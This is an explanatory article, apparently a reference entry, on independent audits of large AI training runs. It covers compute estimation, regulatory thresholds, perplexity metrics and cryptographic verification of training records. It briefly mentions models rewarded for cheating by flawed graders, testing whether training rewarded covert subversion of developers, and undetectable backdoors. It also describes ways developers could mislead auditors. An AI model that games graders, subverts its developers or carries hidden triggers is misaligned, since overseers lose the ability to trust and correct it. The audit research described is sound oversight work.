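# Third-party audits of large AI training runs

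## What it means to audit a training run

In a third-party audit of an AI training run, someone independent of the developer, the company or body that trains the model, examines how a large AI model is being or was trained. The training run is the computation that produces the model or substantially improves it. For the largest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The auditor uses evidence that the public cannot see to check whether the run matches what the developer has said about it, or whether it meets the requirements of a law or safety standard, and reports the result.

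Suppose a developer announces that its newest model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train (a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication), that the training data contained no virology papers, and that engineers halted the run twice for safety tests. A regulator, customer or rival has almost no way to tell whether any of this is true. The finished model contains no readable record of how it was trained, and developers have reasons to keep other information about the training private. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats information about its training and its compute, or computing power, as commercially sensitive.

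### How a run works and what records it leaves

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start random. In the first phase, pretraining, the chips repeatedly take a batch of text from the training data, compute the model's prediction for each next token (a word or word fragment), measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The simplest form of this step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the error on the current batch, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size.

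Say the model in the announcement has 500 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. At 20 million tokens per batch, pretraining takes 500,000 steps. Chips fail often in a cluster this large, so the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Saving one every 1,000 steps produces 500 checkpoints, each taking up a terabyte at two bytes per weight. The training software also logs the error at each step, the speed, hardware faults and restarts.

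Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a grading program or a second model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This phase counts as part of the run. Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, including behaviour that the developer never meant to reward, so the tasks, the grader's code and the scores are also evidence for an auditor.

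Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list records that an auditor would want from each stage of a model's life, with a test to run on each. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add the records of chip use. The ones that bear most on training are these:

| Record | Contents | A check an auditor could run |
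| --- | --- | --- |
| Data lineage | Origin of the training data and every later change to it | Trace a worrying output back to its source text and test the filters that let it through |
| Filtering logs | Material that the developer flagged or threw out, and the rules it used | Confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Checkpoints | The weights at set points in the run | Compare cryptographic fingerprints of the version that went through safety tests and the version in use |
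| Code change logs | History of the training code and settings | Look for changes that nobody authorised or documented |
| Compute records | Which chips worked on which job, and for how long | Reconcile declared use with logged use |
| Board and committee minutes | Objections, deliberations, decisions | Look for a decision to go ahead despite an open safety concern |

The developer writes and stores nearly all of these records, so an auditor who only read them would be trusting a more detailed version of the developer's own account. Records also get deleted for ordinary reasons. In a fictional finding that Gomez and colleagues wrote to illustrate an audit report, a routine deletion schedule had erased an incident's logs before anyone investigated it. Five hundred checkpoints of a terabyte each are obvious candidates for routine deletion too.

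### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim or standard to test, evidence that bears on it, an examiner independent of the developer, and a conclusion that the examiner reports to someone else. Brundage and colleagues give a similar definition, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

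An audit needs a specific claim to test, and this requirement is easy to neglect. "We stopped for safety checks" is close to untestable. A more specific claim would be "We paused at step 200,000, ran these tests on that checkpoint, and resumed only after the head of safety had signed the results." It could be false in several ways, and the checkpoint, the running log and the signed decision would each help expose a falsehood. A developer that chooses its own claims can also choose empty ones. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and they therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well, such as laws and industry best practice.

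The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) combined the parts of an audit in its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, though the subject was not a training run. The claim under review was Anthropic's written argument about the catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR published an original and an updated review in May, with an appendix on its process, and promised to publish again if changes in Anthropic's final public text materially affected its opinions.

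Several related activities share some of these parts. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It describes them as open-ended, with the outside team using its own methods to arrive at a claim about some capability. An audit starts with a claim and checks it. It also examines how the developer conducted the training run, which an evaluation of the model may not reveal. A low score on hacking tasks, for example, doesn't show whether the developer filtered the data, paused when it should have, or used twice the chips it declared. An audit can use an evaluation as evidence, but any weaknesses in the evaluation then weaken the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still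 notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

An internal audit can be just as rigorous as an external one, and often has better access. Gomez and colleagues explain that the internal audit function is designed to report directly to the board and have unrestricted access to internal information. But internal auditors lack distance from the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues place internal audits below their threshold for independence, and their account of aviation suggests why. Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Among the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived undue pressure from management.

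Continuous monitoring means watching a system for changes that might invalidate an earlier finding. Someone still has to judge the alerts it produces against a claim. A government inspection may have every part of an audit and also carry legal force. An inspector can demand entry and impose penalties, while a private auditor sees what a contract or law obliges the developer to show. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, largely because they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. Someone more worried about who pays the auditor may well prefer inspectors.

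### Three cases at the edge

An outside lab that tests a finished model through its public interface is not auditing the training run, because it has seen nothing private. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators were in roughly this position at the end of 2025. Such testing can occasionally refute a developer's claim, though. If the developer says the training data ended in March, and the model accurately recounts an unexpected event from May without a search tool, the claim is false, but no number of such tests could show that it was true.

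A cloud company that rents 15,000 chips to a developer for 60 days counts 15,000 × 24 × 60 = 21.6 million chip-hours. This is decent evidence, since the company needs the count for its bills and the customer can't easily edit it. But the total is the same whether the customer did one large training run, did forty small ones or served a chatbot, and it leaves out chips rented elsewhere. The company also hasn't judged any claim unless somebody gives it one to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme that would give it one. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would verify the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. That could be a useful part of an audit, but it would be a stretch to call it a whole audit, because the provider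 would be verifying only one fact, about a customer whose money it wants.

The third case is the resident assessor, who works inside the developer and reads its training logs. Such arrangements exist. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Infobae reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks.

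OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, presenting the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord. All four are called "embedded assessors", but their jobs differ. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, the safety lab Apollo Research. Apollo will test four stated claims, beginning with "Training did not incentivize subversion", which roughly means that training did not reward the model for working covertly against its developers. Its evidence includes training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training, and it will publish two reports. This is an audit because Apollo will test specific claims and tell outsiders the results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment. According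 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. That looks more like skilled help with monitoring, even though Goodfire will publish what it finds.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's assessors will have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The reply is fair, but it implies that until a standard exists, the developer largely sets the terms of its own examination.

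### Before, during and after a run

The timing of an audit determines what it can still change. Before the run starts, every decision is still open, including the run's size, its data, the test results that would halt it, and whether to begin at all. However, the auditor can examine only plans, which are easy to write. The most valuable outcome at this stage may be a binding list of the records that the developer must keep, because nobody can recover a checkpoint once it has been deleted.

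During the run the developer can still remove data, repair a grader that rewards cheating, go back to an earlier checkpoint or stop. Brundage and colleagues treat a training run as an event that can trigger its own review, whereas slow-moving matters such as governance are reviewed every six or twelve months. Their four AI Assurance Levels grade confidence in an audit's findings. At the upper levels, auditors would review decisions about training runs as the company makes them. If the example run uses the 15,000 rented chips, pausing it for three days would idle 1.08 million chip-hours, or 5% of the total, at a cost of about $2.2 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The developer can recover some of this money by giving the chips other work, but it can't recover the three days, which may matter more to it if it is racing competitors.

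After the run, the compute has been used and the weights exist. The auditor can examine the complete record, and a bad finding can still hold back a release, restrict the developer's own use of the model, force further training or lead to the correction of a false public statement. But the finding comes too late if a thief has already copied the weights or the model has already done harm inside the company. Gomez and colleagues list both theft and internal misuse among the dangers that precede any public release. It is also hard to say when a run is over, since developers continue to train models they have already released, and an audit after one version is often an audit during the training of the next.

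### From verifiable claims to frontier AI auditing

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020). Over 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders were poorly placed to judge whether the organisations lived up to them. The report's remedy was the "verifiable claim", a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. One of its ten recommendations, a modest one, was that a coalition set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party auditing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no established techniques for auditing AI systems. Two of their other proposals now look like components of a training-run audit. One was for audit trails, which record critical information about how a system was developed and deployed. The other was for at least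 one laboratory to estimate in great detail the computing power used in a single project.

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues also said that an audit could be done by an independent body with government-backed powers of sanction, by an agency auditing within a government, by a private expert organisation, or even internally, if the results were published.

The January 2026 definition is stricter. Brundage and colleagues now define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It requires deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An internal audit no longer qualifies, even if the company publishes it. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December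 2025, although they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage risk, among the first audits at their lowest assurance level.

The same paper contains an objection to auditing training runs, or at least to auditing them alone. An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger, because a less guarded internal model may do the damage while the company's flagship is in good order. Brundage and colleagues therefore make the whole company the main unit of an audit. They are probably right, but a company-wide audit still depends on facts about training. Without an account of how the company used its chips, for instance, an auditor could easily miss a major run that the company never announced.

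An auditor could try to find out four things about a training run: how much computation the run used; whether the developer carried it out as declared, with the data, code and settings it described; whether the developer did other training that it did not declare to anyone; and whether the developer conducted the run safely, stopping where its own rules or the law required.

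## Measuring how much computation a run used

Laws on advanced AI mostly use the size of a training run to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Regulators can't examine every model, and nobody knows before a run starts what the finished model will be able to do. But the developer can estimate the run's size in advance, because it knows roughly how many chips it has booked and for how long.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A large run is hard to hide because it needs a big data centre that draws a lot of power. The owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Operations are easy to count, and only a few companies can make the chips. The argument also assumes that general-purpose models improve predictably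 as developers use more compute. Critics' main objection now is that this link may weaken, which would make the number of operations a poor guide to danger.

### Two ways to count

A developer can estimate the count from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The number of operations in a training run is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are the weights used to process a given token, since many large models route each token through only a fraction of their weights. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each active weight by a number and add the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per weight. Working out the correction takes about 4 more: 2 to trace the error back through the layer and 2 to find the slope of the error with respect to the weight. The formula ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the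 text, which is minor for short passages but can be considerable for very long ones.

The other estimate comes from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer trained it on 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 4 × 10^6 seconds (about 46 days). The second formula then gives 3 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 4 × 10^6, which is also 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

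Agreement between the model count and the hardware count is useful to an auditor because their inputs come from different places. For the model count, the auditor needs the configuration file, the batch size, the number of steps and the log of tokens read, including repeated text. A checkpoint confirms the number of weights. For the hardware count, the auditor needs the scheduler's record of which chips ran the job, the chips' specifications, the log of training speed and, if the developer rented the chips, the bills. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that compute providers could probably use their billing and hardware data to tell large-scale training from other work and estimate its size. They can't currently see what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

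Utilisation is the uncertain number. Chips and hours alone give only a maximum, here 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so auditors can't tell from the bills that the run stayed below 10^26. If the developer declares only half the tokens, the count based on the model and its tokens drops to 2.4 × 10^25, which is consistent with the bills only if utilisation was 20%. A badly run cluster could have utilisation that low. An auditor could check by timing the training code for a few minutes on the same kind of chips.

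Honest counts can also differ depending on whether they include repeated work. After a crash, the cluster goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats some steps. To save memory, developers often have the chips redo the prediction arithmetic during the correction, which can add up to 2 operations per weight per token and would raise the total in the example to 6.4 × 10^25. Peak speed depends on the number format. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so an auditor who uses the wrong figure from the specification sheet will be off by about a factor of two.

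### What goes into the total

The developer mentioned earlier announced 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. If all the weights are active, pretraining alone would use exactly that much, so the developer either did almost no reinforcement learning or left it out of the total.

The larger example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and trains on all of them. Writing a token takes 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so this phase adds 8 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that an older, larger model, with 1.25 × 10^12 active parameters, had earlier written 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the pretraining data, which took 2 × 1.25 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer kept 30% of that text and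 discarded the rest.

| Work counted, each row adding to the one above | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Training on the reinforcement learning attempts | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing those attempts | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the synthetic text that the developer kept | 8.75 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the synthetic text that it threw away | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

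All five totals are above the European Union's threshold. The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities in a stricter "systemic risk" tier. It presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and other work that enhances capability, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers what developers should estimate and how.

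A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its dataset, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025) points out. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will. The notice must include the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). The example run would pass 10^25 on its tenth day, so in practice the developer would be reporting a forecast.

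California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, has a higher threshold and a different list of what counts toward it. Its "frontier models" are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Synthetic data generation isn't on the list. The plainer reading leaves it out, although a regulator could argue that it is part of the original run. On the plainer reading, the example totals 8.0 × 10^25 operations and isn't a frontier model. Two later updates of 1.2 × 10^25 each would bring it to 1.04 × 10^26, over the threshold, though neither would be large enough to attract attention. An auditor therefore needs the records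 of every update, including those made after release.

Industry has lobbied against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture, because a developer is unlikely to use all of a synthetic dataset. That premise is reasonable, but leaving the compute out would let developers shift work from training to writing better training text, which would reduce the run's recorded size while the model stayed just as capable.

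Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, raises the same problem more severely. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^24, the second figure alone badly understates the compute that went into the small model. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Commission's guidelines add in the original model's compute when deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which is a test with a lower threshold.

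### The case against size

In December 2026 Anthropic supplied the best evidence so far against the 10^26 threshold. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally assumed more, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow definition of training doesn't explain why the figure is low.

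Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. He had put them at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The formula gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the old inputs and about 7.3 × 10^25 for the new ones. He had inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic was likely to earn on each token it sold, so an error about how efficiently the company's chips ran carried over into his estimate of training compute. An auditor with the configuration file and the token log could read the parameter and token counts directly.

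Anthropic attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning that better designs, data and training methods let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now take 10^26. If developers cut it threefold again every year, matching that model would take less than 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year, and a regulator who lowers it will have to lower it again.

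McCandlish said that compute is still an important foundation of AI research, and he doesn't conclude that regulators should stop using size as a criterion. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had already fallen outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'.

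Nesov points out that Anthropic referred only to "most" models, so its strongest ones, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, could have used more than 10^26 operations. The largest runs may well still produce the most dangerous models. Size would then be useful for choosing which runs to examine first, but much less useful for concluding that a model isn't dangerous.

### Spending, revenue and measured capability

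Some lawmakers have proposed measuring a run by its cost, which ordinary accountants know how to check. At $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining run in the example would cost about $67 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same terms about $139 million. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used both compute and cost. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the bill's test for fine-tuned models, which combined a compute threshold with a cost of more than $10 million, calculated at the average market price of cloud compute when the fine-tuning began. If that price halves, a developer can do twice as much training before reaching the cost threshold.

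Revenue tests apply to companies, which fits Brundage and colleagues' view that the company is the right unit to audit. SB 53 defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. But a revenue test misses government projects and new laboratories that have billions from investors but nothing to sell. Spending is a better measure than revenue because it also covers experiments and research that a single run's compute count leaves out.

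Measured capability is closer than computation to what regulators care about. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it targeted every large model regardless of risk, and that the experts he then brought together wanted risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" considered alongside its size. To use capability, regulators would need to combine many tests into one measure. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, building on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues. In a common version of the method, a model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals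 the difficulty succeeds half the time. Because all models and tests are on one scale, two models' scores can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests.

Capability can't be scored until there is a model to test, so a score can't be used to decide who must give notice before a run begins. A developer that wants a low score can also get one by testing carelessly.

Another possible trigger is how much AI is speeding up AI research. A panel that Newsom convened in 2026 recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In September, Anthropic had already proposed three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of research that AI performs, how well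 people oversee its agents, and how the company divides up its compute. The share of research that AI performs is hard to determine even with inside access. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the conclusion.

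### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, measures this as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, in text it has not trained on. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

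OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives those two values for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. GPT-4 was at about 0.91. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. The appeal of using perplexity over a compute threshold is that the loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thought it "directionally much better than just compute", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

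Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which illustrate the objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

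| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, a considerably more capable model. Radar Digital cautions that the scores come from tests run with different settings, but those differences probably don't explain a 12-point gap in o3's favour. Pachocki had himself conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that a flawed grader would then do more damage. A FLOP count can at least include the computation used for reinforcement learning.

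Comparing losses between companies is even harder. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which a rival can't use. Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token, the same quality of prediction over a whole document gives a loss of 0.88 per token instead of 0.80, a difference almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would fix this, but companies would still need to test on the same text. A developer close to a limit would also want its loss to look worse, and could do this by training on less of the kind of text used in the test.

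An independent auditor could remove some of these difficulties by keeping a secret set of test documents and running each developer's pretrained model on it. Running the example model on a billion tokens would take 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about half an hour on 1,000 of the same chips at 40% utilisation. This would add little to an audit that has already counted the run's compute. If the model's loss were much lower than that of earlier models trained with the same number of operations, the auditor would have good reason to suspect better algorithms and to treat a run below the legal threshold as though it were above it.

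## Checking that a run was carried out as declared

Two runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can produce very different models, because the FLOP count doesn't depend on what the chips were computing. The developer in the opening example says its training data contained no virology papers. An auditor can search the data for virology, but the files the developer hands over may not be the ones it trained on. The search is therefore of little use until the auditor has checked that the model's weights came from the declared data, code and procedure.

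Practical proposals for checking a run recompute only pieces of it. A government that repeated every run in full would spend as much on compute as all the developers put together, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A full repeat would also produce slightly different weights, even if everyone were honest.

### From chip snapshots to a training transcript

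Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design that later proposals still draw on (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022). The auditor could equally be a regulator or a rival government. Shavit assumes that the developer will break the rules if it expects to get away with it. The design has five steps:

1. At random moments during training, firmware (software built into the chip) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores this weight snapshot. The chip keeps only a hash of it, a short string that would come out completely different if a single bit of the snapshot changed.
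2. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. It gives the auditor hashes of these files, which commit it to their contents without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks chips at random, inspects them physically for tampering and reads the hashes they have logged.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript of the run that produced it.
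5. The developer loads the real files onto a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The machines confirm that the files match the hashes, recompute sample stretches of the training, and test the transcript against the rules. The auditor sees the verdicts but not the data.

A snapshot covers only part of the model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers, which the data and settings determine almost completely. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second, legitimate-looking training history that ends in exactly those numbers, but nobody has proved this.

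The number of inspections needed depends on the share of the developer's chips that a run uses. By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,030 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 4% chance of belonging to the run. If each chip in the run logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having logged at least one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among the same 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year, so the design suits only very large runs.

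Shavit lists the properties that an authentic transcript would let an auditor check. The rules in the middle column are illustrations.

| Property of the run | A rule that depends on it | Check on the trusted cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total compute | Developers must report runs above 10^25 FLOP | Work out the count from the model's size and the tokens |
| Kinds of data | No code for exploiting security flaws | Search the training data |
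| Share of reinforcement learning | No more than 20% of training steps | Count the steps of each kind |
| Benchmark results | No model above an agreed score on hacking tasks | Run the tasks on the final weights |

Rules can also combine these. One of Shavit's examples would cap a model's benchmark score only if the developer had used more than a set amount of compute on reinforcement learning for writing code.

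The chip is the weakest part of the design. Shavit noted in 2023 that developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates that the technology is one to five years away.

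An auditor working with a cooperative developer could start without snapshots. The transcript and the trusted cluster are enough to test whether the declared training leads to the weights now in use, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial re-running of this kind can verify practically all properties of a run. But the auditor would then lose independent evidence from the chips themselves, including any sign of a run for which the developer has offered no transcript.

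### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Shavit's idea of recomputing samples of a training run comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over model ownership. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can produce the checkpoints and the order of the data. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts that segment if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. A successful proof is evidence that whoever produced it did the training.

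Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training images. Each run took 78,000 steps. They repeated the training from the same starting weights with the data in the same order, then measured the distance between the repeat and the original on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. The distance was about 0.001 after one step and about 0.96 after the whole CIFAR-10 run, almost as large as for an unrelated model. The verifier therefore checks short stretches of training, restarting from a recorded checkpoint each time.

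The scheme's security has held up less well. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include all seven of the scheme's original authors, concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both robustness and scaling to large models as unsolved.

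An auditor also has a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model. Someone who stole a model wants to avoid the cost of training, so proof of training is good enough for the court if faking it costs more than training the model. A developer hiding part of its data has already paid for training and may be willing to pay again for a convincing false record.

Choi and colleagues addressed this problem with proof-of-training-data, which is meant to show that a particular dataset, and no other, produced the weights. One of the two tools they added to recomputation is a rule that the developer must derive its starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document would then change the whole order, which makes it much harder to fit a false dataset to existing checkpoints.

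The other tool is a memorisation test. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, the score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is the prediction error from the previous section. If the developer has reported the order truthfully, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. This is cheap to test, because the auditor only has to run the model, not train it.

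The main experiments used a 124-million-weight GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to a billion weights. The jump appeared where expected, even when they sampled only 1% of the data, and it was clearer in the larger models. The new tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the training. They could distinguish stretches of training that used all the declared data from stretches that skipped some of it. Recomputation, which takes more compute, also exposed a stretch into which the experimenters had mixed 5% undeclared computer code.

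Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can't run a memorisation test on text whose existence the developer has concealed, and that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of the run would probably go undetected. The method therefore can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training material during the run, so the developer can't commit to that material in advance.

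That last gap has become serious. Reinforcement learning accounted for 40% of the compute in the larger example of the previous section. An auditor could still recompute updates from the logged attempts, but would also have to check that the model generated those attempts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking declared use of a model by re-running it on a random sample of prompts, and this could work here too if the developer saved the random seeds. Re-running wouldn't replace the advance commitment that makes the pretraining check hard to cheat.

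### How many pieces to recompute

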